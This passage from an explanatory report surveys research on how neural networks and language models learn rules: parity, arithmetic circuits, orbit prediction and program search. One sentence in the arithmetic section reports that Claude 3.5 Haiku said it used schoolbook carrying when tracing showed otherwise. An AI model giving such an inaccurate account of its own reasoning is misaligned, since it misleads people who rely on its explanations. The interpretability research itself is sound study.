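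Van Rossem and Saxe followed the network's internal state, the list of values it carries from one symbol to the next. At first, training gave nearly every sequence its own state, which amounts to memorising them. Then states began to merge. The sequences 0 and 11, for example, both contain an even number of 1s, so the right answers are the same for both whatever bits follow. If their states are close together and only one gives the right output, moving the other closer to it reduces the error. Training therefore tends to pull such states together, even though the loss has no term for the number of states.

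In their simplified model, two states merge only if the right answers agree after every continuation in the training data and

C < N·G^(n − m).

Here N is the number of continuations, n is the length of the shortest one, and m is the length of the shorter of the two sequences. G, which is less than 1, is the factor by which the starting weights shrink the distance between states at each step, and C is a constant that depends on the design. The condition is easier to meet with more data, smaller starting weights or longer sequences. In the experiments, all 103,460 pairs that merged agreed on every later answer. With enough data and small enough starting weights, accuracy on sequences of 100 bits jumped from chance to 100%.

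Once every step from an existing state leads to another existing state, the network can process an input of any length without reaching a new state. The final network had many more states than the two that parity needs, but merging the redundant ones on paper left exactly two. A fixed set of states also avoids the gradual decay that made the LSTM miscount a's and b's.

The recurrent network's design supplied one important part, the use of the same step for every symbol, but the network learned the two states and the rule for moving between them. Van Rossem and Saxe got similar results on tasks defined by randomly generated sets of states, so the finding isn't specific to parity. It applies less clearly to transformers, which have no repeated step of this kind. In a transformer trained on modular subtraction, the attention patterns merged but the hidden states did not.

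## How language models do arithmetic

A language model picks up arithmetic from ordinary text, unlike the networks in the previous section, which learned one task from examples that researchers had prepared. Given "226 − 68 =", it can produce 158 without writing out any steps. In some models, every number up to about 1,000 is a single token, the unit of text that a model reads and writes, so the whole calculation takes one pass through the layers. The model could be looking up stored answers, following a procedure, or doing something in between. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) sorts most earlier work into two camps, one that finds an algorithm and one that finds a collection of shortcuts.

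### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for the part of Llama3-8B that does the calculation. They used activation patching: they ran the model on one problem, such as 226 − 68, but replaced one component's output with its output on another problem, such as 21 + 17. If the answer shifts from 158 towards 38, the component matters. They found that a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position, and the feed-forward layers (the small ordinary networks inside each block) in the second half of the model then produce the answer.

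Keeping only the important components and replacing the rest with their average outputs preserved 96% of the model's performance. This figure is based on comparing the right answer's score with the highest score, using only problems that the full model gets right. It is not the share of those problems that the reduced model answered correctly.

In the layers that produce the answer, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of the total, were enough. Many of them respond to a recognisable pattern. Some are active when an operand or the result lies in a certain range, such as results between 150 and 180. Others respond to a particular digit or remainder, such as a remainder of 2 when an operand is divided by 5. Each pattern fits many answers, but a few together can single one out. For example, only three numbers between 150 and 180 end in 8, and of those only 158 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided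 by 3.

Of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation, 91% matched at least one such pattern. The criterion was fairly loose. A neuron counted as a match if the problems that activated it most had a 60% overlap with those that fit the pattern. Switching off all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on matching problems from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and had less effect on other problems. One would expect such a partial drop if several types support each answer.

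Nikankin and colleagues conclude that Llama3-8B does arithmetic by combining a "bag of heuristics", rather than by following a robust algorithm or memorising answers. With numbers up to 300, it got 97% of additions and 84% of multiplications right. When it failed, it had enough relevant neurons, but together they supported the right answer slightly less than when it succeeded. In another model, Pythia-6.9B, such neurons developed gradually during training. They already accounted for most of the accuracy at the first checkpoint where the model was good at arithmetic, so there was no sign of a late switch between mechanisms like the one in grokking.

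### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, began with how models represent numbers. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They modelled the activations for a number a as weighted sums of nine quantities: a itself, and

cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

A circle combined with a straight line makes a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. Here, four circles share one line. The first three circles repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers, so 36 and 46, which differ by 10, have the same position on each of them, but they have different positions on the fourth.

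To test whether GPT-J uses this structure, they gave the model a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced its activations for that number with the helix's values for the right one. The table shows how much this raised the right answer's score at the best layer for each method.

| Replacement | Increase in score |
|---|---|
| Actual activations for the right number | 8.34 |
| Helix | 7.21 |
| Circles without the line | 6.83 |
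| Directions in which the activations vary most | 6.13 |
| Polynomial in a | 3.09 |

The helix had 86% of the effect of the actual activations. It also worked for numbers left out of the fitting, while a helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no effect. Removing the helix from the activations did about as much damage as removing the whole layer's activations for that number.

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add angles, much like the small networks trained on clock arithmetic. In GPT-J, some middle layers combine the helices for a and b into one for a + b, and later layers convert it into an answer. When the researchers replaced the inputs to the most important neurons with fitted waves of the four periods, the model kept roughly 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs.

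Adding sizes alone would be much less reliable. A straight line accounted for 99.7% of the variation in GPT-J's number representations, but adding positions along it gave the right answer for less than 20% of sums below 100. GPT-J itself got over 80% right. The small circles help to separate neighbouring numbers, as the extra frequencies did in clock arithmetic.

The fit leaves several things unexplained. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that adds the angles, so the evidence shows its inputs and outputs but not how it works. The helix for a + b fitted less well in Llama3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models at 98%. That model may use other methods as well. GPT-J appears to represent three-digit numbers differently from smaller ones.

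When GPT-J gave a wrong number, it was off by exactly 10 in 74% of cases. These errors seem to arise when the model converts the helix into an answer, a step in which numbers 10 apart get similarly high scores. Forgetting to carry is probably not the cause, because answers that were 10 too low were not especially common when the units digits added up to more than 10.

### One shared code or separate shortcuts

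The two findings could be descriptions of the same neurons. Suppose that a neuron is active whenever

cos(2π(s − 50)/100) > 0.8,

where s is the sum. It would respond to sums from 40 to 60, and in a test with sums below 100 it would look like a range detector. With a period of 10 and 5 in place of 50, it would respond to sums ending in 4, 5 or 6. Neurons that respond to remainders are periodic by definition.

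Such neurons are common. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) applied the same classification to the addition neurons that Llama-3-8B uses for symbols, word problems and code. On symbolic sums, 808 neurons responded to digit patterns in the result, 596 to its remainder and 387 to its range, with some neurons in more than one group. But these labels only describe when a neuron is active, so a range neuron could be part of a periodic code or a separate shortcut that raises the scores of answers in that range.

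Measuring what each neuron contributes would show whether the neurons share a code or are separate shortcuts. If they share a code, a neuron that is active with period 10 should change the model's activations in the plane of the period-10 circle. Erasing everything the neurons contribute outside the circles should then leave accuracy almost unchanged. If they are separate shortcuts, accuracy should fall after this erasure.

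Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, made the first part of this measurement in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Removing 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer, cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while removing all the others cut it only to 86%. The 28 neurons formed groups with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group's output lay mainly in the plane for its own period. For 18 + 4, the outputs within a group added up to an arrow pointing roughly at the angle for 22.

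The model used the same neurons for dates and times. Asked for the month six months after August, it first computed 6 + 8 = 14, then converted 14 into February. When Feucht and colleagues moved activations from such questions into ordinary sums, the model usually gave the expected number, but sometimes gave 114 instead of 14. They suggest this happened because questions about months do not require the model to represent hundreds. A periodic code would also make this mistake likely, because 100 is a multiple of all six periods, which puts 14 and 114 at the same position on every circle.

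This is good evidence for a shared code in that layer. However, Feucht and colleagues selected neurons whose output lay in the directions that carry the sum, whereas Nikankin and colleagues ranked neurons by their effect on the answer across 16 layers. Nikankin and colleagues' larger set could still contain separate shortcuts. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) makes the related point that heuristics and exact computation can coexist in one model.

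### A rough size and an exact last digit

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They trained a more readable substitute for the model's feed-forward layers, used it to find the internal features that led to the answer, and then altered those features in the model itself. They found two parallel paths. One used the approximate sizes of the numbers to estimate a sum near 92. The other used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together, these results give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

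Suppressing the features for the final 6 changed the answer to 98 but did not change the tens digit. Suppressing the features for approximate size did not affect the last-digit path.

Numbers with the same last digit are at least 10 apart, so the rough path only has to come within 5 of the right answer. That margin is about 5% of 95 but only 0.5% of 950, so the same method needs much greater relative precision on larger sums. If the rough path misses by too much, the answer will have the right last digit but be 10 too high or too low, which is the error GPT-J made most often.

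The features were also active outside explicit sums. The one for adding 6 and 9 was active when the model predicted the publication year of a journal's volume 36, which required adding 36 to 1959. Reusing the feature this way is more general than looking up stored sums, although the feature itself works like one entry in a table of single-digit additions.

### Newer models and longer sums

The periodic code doesn't explain every model equally well. *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) studied Gemma4-12B, which writes numbers one digit at a time. For each kind of problem, it found 22 directions in the model's activations that largely control the answer. Copying the values along these directions from one problem to another made the model give the first problem's answer in 69% to 86% of cases. But the 11 directions closest to periodic waves recovered only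 23% of that effect, compared with 84% in Llama3.1-8B. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that in models trained on addition from scratch, how the tokenizer splits numbers determines whether periodic structure appears.

Gemma4-12B also represents the whole answer before writing its first digit. Juan and colleagues took pairs of answers with the same first digit, such as 52 and 57, and swapped the part of the representation that has little effect on the digit being written. The model still wrote the first digit correctly, but the next digit changed to match the other answer in 77.6% of cases. Schoolbook addition instead starts with the units column and moves left.

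On long sums, the treatment of carries differs from the schoolbook method as well. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, had Qwen3-4B add three ten-digit numbers. They found that its activations vary smoothly with a quantity that combines all the columns to the right, each with a tenth of the weight of the one before. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens column adds up to 14 and the units column to 11, so for the hundreds column this quantity is

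1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51.

Rounding down gives the correct carry, 1. Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates the value before rounding with some noise, so a value just below a whole number can end up just above it, making the digit off by one. Column addition avoids this problem because it passes on an exact whole number at each step.

A network can learn to carry exactly under some conditions. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a small transformer, trained only on multiplication, that forms an explicit representation of the carry when given a suitable format. The paper suggests that large pretrained models don't do this because their training data never required them to carry systematically.

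### Answers without written working

High accuracy therefore doesn't show that a model uses the schoolbook procedure. Adding angles is a compact method that, with enough precision, could produce every two-digit sum. But circles with periods up to 100 can't by themselves distinguish 14 from 114, and none of these experiments shows that a language model has an internal procedure that works for numbers of any length. The mechanisms are still too structured to count as memorisation, because the same neurons contribute to many different sums.

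These findings concern answers that a model gives without intermediate steps. If a model writes out column addition, each step is a small sum, and the text preserves the digits and carries. If it calls a calculator, it only has to copy the numbers in and the result out. Either way, it could add far larger numbers than it can when answering immediately. Success with these methods therefore doesn't show how a model produces immediate answers, and the limits on immediate answers don't apply to these methods.

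A model's own explanation isn't reliable evidence either. When the Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it got 95, it answered that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens.

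## Planetary orbits and the law of gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer that can predict where planets will go has learned the law of gravity. They concluded that it hadn't. Two replies from February 2026 disagree with that conclusion, one because of how the transformer received its data and the other because of how Vafa and colleagues tested it.

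### Two descriptions of an orbit

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described each planet's path as an ellipse with the sun at one focus. If r is the distance from the sun and θ is the angle measured from the planet's closest point, the ellipse is

r = a(1 − e²)/(1 + e·cos θ),

where a is half the length of the ellipse and e, between 0 and 1, is how stretched it is. With a rule for how fast the planet moves along its path, this gives its position at any time. Isaac Newton later gave a formula for the force between any two masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r,

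F = G·m₁·m₂/r²,

where G is a constant.

Kepler's laws and Newton's law of gravity are closely related. A planet on a circular orbit accelerates towards the sun at 4π²r/T², where r is the radius of the orbit and T is the time the planet takes to go round once. By Kepler's third law, multiplying r by 4 multiplies T by 8, so the acceleration is 4/8² = 1/16 as large. Newton's formula gives the same result. In a thread about the research, Vafa (2025) says that Newton didn't add much for someone who cares only about orbits. Newton's contribution was a set of laws that also explain pendulums, cannonballs and rockets.

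### Accurate orbits and wrong forces

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. They left out the planets' pull on one another, so every orbit was an exact ellipse. They recorded positions every week or every six months and divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins. They then trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next bin. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation (R² above 0.9999). Even 100 steps ahead, its average squared error was less than a thousandth of the error from repeating the last known position.

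In Newton's mechanics, a planet's future motion depends only on its state, which consists of the masses and their relative positions and velocities. A model that works from the state should also use it on a new task. Vafa and colleagues tested this with a method they call an inductive bias probe. They made 100 datasets of 100 examples each, in which the output was a weighted sum of the numbers in the state. They trained a separate copy of the transformer on each dataset, a step called fine-tuning, and compared the copies' predictions on new inputs.

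Many functions fit 100 examples, so the probe doesn't score accuracy. For two inputs x and x′, it calculates

−E[(m(x) − m(x′))²],

where m is a copy's prediction and E is the average over the 100 datasets. This is close to zero if the copies almost always give x and x′ the same output. Vafa and colleagues did the same calculation for an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state. If the transformer relied on the state, its values would match the oracle's. They didn't. The transformer often gave similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in similar states.

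Next they fine-tuned the transformer to predict force. For our solar system, they gave it the true force for 1% of the observations, and it predicted the rest poorly. They then used 10,000 simulated systems and applied symbolic regression, a search for an explicit formula, to five random samples of the predicted forces.

| Sample | Formula for the force | Depends on distance? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45)/(1/r + m₂) | Yes |
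| 2 | cos(cos(2.19·m₁)) | No |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) | No |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) | Yes |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) | No |

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer extrapolates as if it constructs a different law for each sample. That reading is a little too literal. All five samples came from one test set and one fine-tuned model, and a formula search returns its best candidate even when no short formula fits well. The disagreement among the five results shows that the predictions didn't follow any clear compact formula, not that the model contained five different ones.

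The search found the inverse-square law from the oracle's predictions in all five samples, so it could find the law when the predictions were good enough. But this oracle was only a lookup table that found the two most similar states in its training data and used their forces. Like the method in the report's opening example, which returns the nearest stored answer, it contained no formula. The experiment therefore tests whether a model works from the right quantities, and a correct formula from the search wouldn't have shown that the transformer used that formula.

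The test was also fairly easy. Vafa and colleagues gave the model two true forces from each test system and scored it only on states similar to those in training, so distance from the training range can't explain the failure. They also trained a transformer on systems of two bodies with similar masses, to check whether having one dominant star had caused the failure. The formula derived from that model's predictions was m₁/e^r, which decreases with distance, as gravity does, but is still wrong.

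Vafa and colleagues' results on the board game Othello suggest an explanation. Models trained on lists of moves almost always predicted legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned them to reconstruct the board, the reconstructed board was often wrong but still allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. The models seem to have kept mostly what they needed to predict the next move. Similarly, a description of the ellipse could be enough to predict a planet's next position.

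The probe isn't a complete measure of what training provides, though, because on Othello it didn't detect something useful that the transformer had learned about the board. The trained transformer scored no better on the probe than an untrained one, but after fine-tuning to say which player had more pieces on the board, the trained transformer was right 95.6% of the time and the untrained one 75.4%.

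### Language models with the same data

Language models might do better, because their training text includes descriptions of Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (all 2025) a planet's position at 450 times and the force at ten of those times. They called the forces "outcomes" in the prompt and asked the models for the missing ones.

Anyone who guessed the inverse-square law could predict the other outcomes in a system from one known value, because the masses don't change. In the example prompt, the outcome is 2.908 × 10⁻⁵ when the planet is at (−26.06, −7.01). There r² is 728.3, so the outcome times r² is 0.0212. At the last position r² is 656.5, so the predicted outcome is 0.0212/656.5, or about 3.23 × 10⁻⁵.

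Most of the models' predictions were poor. Symbolic regression gave a force proportional to m₁ for o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and to 1/(m₂ − 0.50) for Claude Sonnet 4. Neither formula includes distance. However, the test used only five solar systems, and the models are now old.

Panchekha's *Can LLMs accelerate science?* describes a harder, informal test run after the release of GPT-5. Panchekha simulated about 15,000 observations of a sun and a Mars-like planet as seen from an Earth-like one, then told ChatGPT Pro that they came from a "nanocircuit" experiment. After 67 minutes, the model had considered a sum of two circles, which amounts to a planet circling the sun, but it had not reached ellipses. The test was a single attempt, and Panchekha acknowledges that hiding the fact that the measurements were spherical may have made the task too hard.

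In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa describes the question as whether AI models have gotten from predictions to laws "so far." He doesn't claim that they are incapable of it.

### Continuous positions and a short memory

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the failure to the 7,000 bins. Each bin is about 2 million kilometres wide, and the transformer receives it as a separate symbol, like the numbers in the clock-arithmetic tables. The transformer therefore has to learn from examples which bins are next to each other. It learned this imperfectly, and its representations of the bins preserved position with an R² of only about 0.86.

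They therefore gave the transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers. But the transformer makes a long forecast by using each prediction as the next input, and small errors grew until the planet fell into the sun or flew off. To prevent this, they added random noise to the past positions during training but kept the correct next position as the answer, so the network learned to correct errors. With a suitable amount of noise, the transformer continued the ellipses accurately and did better than the version with bins at every amount of training data. Without noise, it could do worse than the best version with bins when data were plentiful, which would explain why Vafa and colleagues, who also tried continuous coordinates, preferred bins.

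A network can predict accurate ellipses without computing forces. To find out what the network computed, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues used linear probes, which test whether a weighted sum of a network's activations matches a chosen quantity. They compared a transformer that received only the last two positions with one that received the last 100.

| Quantity | R² with 2 positions | R² with 100 positions |
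|---|---|---|
| Gravitational force | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Size, shape and direction of the ellipse | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

With a context of 100 past positions, the network seems to fit an ellipse to them and extend it, as Kepler would have done. Given only two positions, it seems to predict the motion from the gravitational force. At context lengths in between, the network shifted gradually from one method to the other. The network with the longer context also made better long forecasts, because fitting a curve to many points is less sensitive to noise in any one of them.

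Newton's law explains why two positions can be enough. If h is a short time step and g is the planet's acceleration, then

next position ≈ 2·(current position) − (previous position) + g·h².

Suppose a planet circles the sun at distance 1 with speed 1, so that its acceleration towards the sun is 1, and let the time step h be 0.1. The planet is now at (1, 0), and one step ago it was at (0.9950, −0.0998). Continuing in a straight line would put it at (1.0050, 0.0998). The acceleration shifts that point by h² = 0.01 towards the sun, to (0.9950, 0.0998), which is correct to four decimal places. A network given only the last two positions can't fit an ellipse to a long history, so it needs something equivalent to the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass.

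Liu, Sanborn and colleagues chose a limit of two positions because they already knew that Newton's equation of motion is second-order. They therefore supplied part of the structure, but a fairly small part. Pendulums and weights on springs also obey second-order equations, so the network still had to learn from the orbits how gravity changes with distance.

An R² of 0.9 doesn't show that a network uses a quantity, since both networks reached it even for the quantities they apparently didn't rely on. The probes show only that the force can be read from the activations. As Liu, Sanborn and colleagues acknowledge, that is different from having the law stated explicitly. The network never outputs an equation, and the researchers had to know which quantity to look for.

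### Whether fine-tuning damaged the evidence

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, object to testing a network by fine-tuning it, because this changes the network's weights and may destroy the knowledge that the test is supposed to reveal. They repeated the orbit experiment with a transformer of the same size and compared several ways of extracting the force from it. They tested these methods on 50 sets of orbits from outside the range of the original training data.

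| Method | Correlation with the true force | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw positions | 0.45 | 65.2% |
| Linear probe on the unchanged network | 0.91 | 24.5% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 | 45.3% |
| Fine-tuning every layer | 0.05 | 81.5% |

The unchanged network therefore contained a good deal of information about the force, which was easier to extract from the network than from the positions alone. Internò and colleagues found that fine-tuning weakened the signals for speed and for distance from the star but left the signal for mass intact. They attribute this to the fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass, so the training did not require the network to preserve a general account of the physics.

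This explanation fits the first force test by Vafa and colleagues, which used the eight planets of our solar system, but not the test that produced the five formulas, where the stars' masses varied tenfold. Fine-tuning could still have damaged the network in that test, but not because all the stars had the same mass.

Fine-tuning a network during a test can also make it seem to have learned more beforehand than it had. Internò and colleagues tested networks that predicted a simulated supernova badly. A linear probe's estimates of the energy had a correlation of about 0.2 with the true values. Fine-tuning every layer raised the correlation to 0.71, because the network learned the energy during the test.

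The linear probe didn't recover Newton's law, either. When Internò and colleagues applied symbolic regression to its output, they got a formula of the form

F ≈ P(r, m₂) + 1/r²,

where P is a leftover expression that depends on the distance and the star's mass. They count the 1/r² term as a recovery of the law. But in Newton's formula, doubling the star's mass doubles the whole force, and here the 1/r² term would stay the same. An average error of 24.5% is also large for a law that is exact in the simulation.

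Their results count against the claim in *From Kepler to Newton* that the right model "is impossible to learn" without general assumptions such as smoothness and locality. An ordinary transformer learned part of that model. A correlation of 0.91 corresponds to an R² of about 0.83, which is not far from the 0.9 that Liu, Sanborn and colleagues found with a context of 100. Both are well below the 0.999 they got with a context of two positions.

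The three sets of results are mostly compatible because they answer different questions. Vafa and colleagues tested how a trained transformer behaves when adapted to a new task, which matters to anyone who wants to use it as a starting point for other physics. They avoided probes because many quantities can be read from a network at once, and a probe can't show which of them the network uses. The two replies examined what the network contains. An ordinary transformer trained on orbits seems to contain a rough representation of the force, but standard fine-tuning doesn't make good use of it.

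### Whether an ellipse is a formula

Kepler's description is a rule in the sense used throughout this report, because it is compact and gives the right position for every orbit in the simulations. Vafa and colleagues generated the orbits by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's place on its ellipse at any time. Kepler's and Newton's descriptions agree on all of these orbits at all times, unlike the sine wave and its Taylor polynomial, which agreed only inside the training window, so no amount of this data could show that Newton's description is the right one.

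In the blog post *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Liu argues that the transformer's failure to find Newton's law shouldn't count as a failure to model the world. People can predict the flight of a ball without solving Newton's equations, probably by continuing its curve, and Liu thinks the transformer does something similar with ellipses. This is a fair defence of the network as a predictor of orbits, but it is weaker as evidence that the network learned Kepler's rule exactly, because a network can encode the ellipse's parameters and still continue the curve only approximately. Testing it on orbits larger or more stretched than any in training would help settle this.

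Newton's law applies to some systems that Kepler's ellipses don't describe. If a planet moves around two heavy stars, Newton's law still gives the total force by adding the pull of each star, but the path is generally not an ellipse. Liu makes the same point about chaotic motion and suggests training on more varied tasks. Training on single-star orbits alone did little to favour learning the force, since the network that fitted ellipses made better long forecasts. Adding systems with several heavy bodies would change that, because a network that continued ellipses would get many of its training examples wrong.

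## Networks that write formulas and test them

The transformers trained on orbits did not output equations, so researchers had to look for them in the models' predictions or activations. A network can instead propose a formula or program, which a computer then tests on examples by counting its errors. Singhal and colleagues argue that a pretrained language model is more useful for suggesting programs than for imitating a rule directly. A correct program works on any valid input, including inputs outside the training range. The remaining risk is choosing a wrong program that happens to fit the examples.

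### Balancing fit and length

Symbolic regression is the older form of this idea. One common method, genetic programming, applies the kind of genetic search described earlier to formulas, for example by replacing a plus sign with a multiplication sign. Other methods, such as SINDy, pick a few terms from a fixed list. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also mentions networks trained on large sets of artificial equations to learn which formulas are likely.

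The formula with the best fit isn't always the right one. Suppose that the four points from the report's opening example contain a small measurement error, so that the last one is (3, 9.1) instead of (3, 9). The formula x² misses it by 0.1. A longer formula,

x² + x(x − 1)(x − 2)/60,

passes through all four points, but at x = 10 it gives 112 where the rule gives 100. Symbolic regression therefore usually adds a charge for length, for example

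score = total squared error + λ·(number of symbols),

and looks for the lowest score. Counting every variable, number and operation, x² (written x·x) has 3 symbols and the longer formula has 15. Their squared errors are 0.01 and 0, so the search prefers x² if λ is above 0.01/12, or about 0.0008. But if the extra term were a real part of the rule, the same charge would remove it.

In *DiscoverPhysics*, Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) object that symbolic regression often fits data with complicated formulas that bear little resemblance to the process that produced the data. Penalizing longer formulas reduces this problem, but the search still has to find the right one.

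### Few examples, too many programs

Checking every short program in turn would eventually find the rule. But with an alphabet of ten symbols, there are 10²⁰ possible programs of 20 symbols, and a computer that tested a billion per second would need more than 3,000 years to test them all.

Surprisingly few examples are enough to choose among that many candidates. A program that is wrong on a quarter of all inputs has a chance of 0.75²⁰⁰, or about 10⁻²⁵, of getting 200 random examples right. Even if all 10²⁰ programs were that bad, the expected number that passed would be only about 0.00001. More generally, if there are S symbols in the alphabet and programs have L symbols, the probability that any program with an error rate above ε fits all m examples is at most

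S^L·(1 − ε)^m.

Doubling the length of the program squares the number of candidates but only roughly doubles the number of examples needed. Enumeration therefore needs few examples but an infeasible amount of computing time, whereas gradient training on parity has roughly the opposite problem.

This argument is weaker for programs in a real programming language. For a compact Python program that computes the parity of ten bits, Singhal and colleagues calculate that a bound of this kind guarantees at least 99.5% accuracy with 100,000 examples but guarantees nothing with 200. Parity requires far fewer examples, as the earlier count of 60 showed.

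### Programs proposed by a language model

Singhal and colleagues replace the exhaustive search with guesses from a language model. They show the model 100 labelled examples and ask for up to five Python programs. They then run these programs on another 100 examples the model hasn't seen and keep the one with the fewest errors. They don't give the model the results of its earlier programs. If each guess has probability p of being good, the search takes about 1/p guesses on average, no matter how many possible programs there are.

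Five candidates are also easy to check with the 100 new examples. A program that is wrong on 10% of inputs has a probability of 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003, of getting them all right. The chance that at least one of five such programs would pass is below 0.00014, regardless of how long the programs are.

The researchers tried this on 13 yes-or-no tasks, mostly with inputs of 100 bits or digits. Guessing gives 50% accuracy. The table shows GPT-5-Thinking's accuracy on six of the tasks. In the first two columns, the model saw all 200 labelled examples and had to label new inputs itself. "Tools" means it could write and run code while working.

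| Task | Labels, no tools | Labels, tools | Programs, no tools | Programs, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of all 100 bits | 82.0 | 99.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Parity of ten unknown bits | 47.0 | 79.0 | 50.4 | 100 |
| Matching two kinds of bracket | 57.0 | 59.0 | 79.9 | 100 |
| Prime or not | 55.0 | 62.0 | 52.9 | 100 |
| Prime or not after adding 47 | 47.0 | 56.0 | 64.0 | 80.6 |
| Parity based on SHA-256 | 44.0 | 46.0 | 50.2 | 50.1 |

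With tools and programs, the model scored 100% on ten of the 13 tasks. It scored 96.9% on a cycle-counting task and 80.6% on shifted primality, and it performed at chance on SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles its input.

Ordinary training did far worse than the program search. Singhal and colleagues trained BLOOM-75M, a small transformer, on 100,000 examples of ten-bit parity, 500 times as many as the search used. It got 100% of the training examples right but only 50.7% of the test examples. Shortening the inputs to 20 bits, which leaves only 184,756 possible sets of ten positions, raised its test accuracy to 53.9%.

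Without tools, the language model's programs for ten-bit parity did no better than chance, so it wasn't simply recognizing the answer from the examples. With tools, it could compute the ten positions, for instance by solving the linear equations described earlier. AIDE-ML, an automated system that builds standard machine-learning predictors, used the same model with tools but never got above 55.5% on any task. Success depended on both requiring a program as the answer and letting the model test its ideas along the way.

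Some of the programs also worked on much longer inputs. From 200 examples of length 10, the method found programs for pattern matching and three-bit parity that made no errors on inputs up to length 100. On five ordinary data sets, such as census records used to predict income, it did only about as well as standard methods, probably because those data don't follow a short rule.

### Recognising a known rule

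A language model may find the right program because it learned the rule in training. When the task was to classify numbers as prime or not, GPT-5-Thinking first tried rules based on the last digit and the sum of the digits, then remainders, and finally the Miller–Rabin test, a standard way to check whether a large number is prime. That test matched every label. The examples led the model to primality, but the test itself almost certainly came from its training data.

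The objection applies less to ten-bit parity. The model's training data surely covered parity, but the model couldn't have memorised which of 17 trillion sets of positions the researchers had chosen. On the SHA-256 task, familiarity with the function wasn't enough. A short program can call SHA-256 from a standard library, and the new examples would have confirmed a correct guess, but the model never produced one.

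Recognition is a legitimate way to get a working rule. A graduate who spots n² + 7 also relies on knowing the square numbers. But recognition makes these scores poor evidence that a model could find a rule nobody has written about.

Integer sequences allow a more direct test, because researchers can calculate how many terms are needed to find the rule. Ganeshan (2026), in *Where Induction Runs Out*, used a reference learner that stores a sequence either term by term or as a recurrence, a rule that computes each term from earlier ones. It picks whichever takes fewer bits. If the recurrence uses r earlier terms and its coefficients are polynomials of degree d in the position, the learner should find it after

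(r + 1)(d + 1) + r + 2

terms. Each Fibonacci number is the sum of the previous two, so r = 2, d = 0 and the answer is seven. The learner looks for three constants that satisfy

c₀·aₙ + c₁·aₙ₊₁ + c₂·aₙ₊₂ = 0

throughout the sequence. Seven terms give five such equations, two more than the number of constants.

Ganeshan chose those two extra equations as a safeguard, so the figure of seven doesn't come from description length alone. By the fifth term, the recurrence is already shorter than the list of terms, at 22 bits compared with 25. Still, the formula was exact for 41 of 46 classical sequences and within one term for the other five. Multiplying the Fibonacci numbers by a trillion made no difference, because the recurrence must include its first two terms and so gets longer too.

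The three language models in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, received the first 20 terms of each sequence. They had to give the next three terms, a formula if they could find one, and their confidence, and to state whether they recognised the sequence. The table shows how often they correctly continued sequences that had a stable recurrence.

| Model | Recognised | Not recognised |
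|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 of 10 | 4 of 7 |
| GPT-4o | 4 of 11 | 4 of 9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5 of 6 | 0 of 14 |

Ganeshan concludes that Llama was retrieving known sequences instead of working out their rules. The sample is small, but chance is unlikely to explain Llama's result. If recognition made no difference, the probability of all five correct answers falling among the six recognised sequences would be 6/15,504, or about 0.04%. But famous sequences may also have simpler rules, which would produce the same split. The differences for the other two models are small enough that they could be due to chance. All three models are old, the study relied on their own reports of which sequences they recognised, and 12 of its 180 calls failed.

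### Patterns that don't last

A preference for short rules can produce false discoveries. For example, a sequence that repeats the block 0101010 starts with seven alternating terms, so at the seventh term Ganeshan's learner adopts the rule that the terms alternate. The eighth term is another 0, which refutes that rule, and the learner needs 17 terms to find the true one. The learner made a similar mistake on 21.8% of 440 randomly generated repeating sequences of 0s and 1s.

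Of 20,000 real sequences sampled from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, a public database, 1,887 fitted a recurrence at first, but no recurrence fitted their first 30 terms. Ganeshan then checked every term the database lists for these 1,887 and found that at least 1,698 had no recurrence of the permitted kind.

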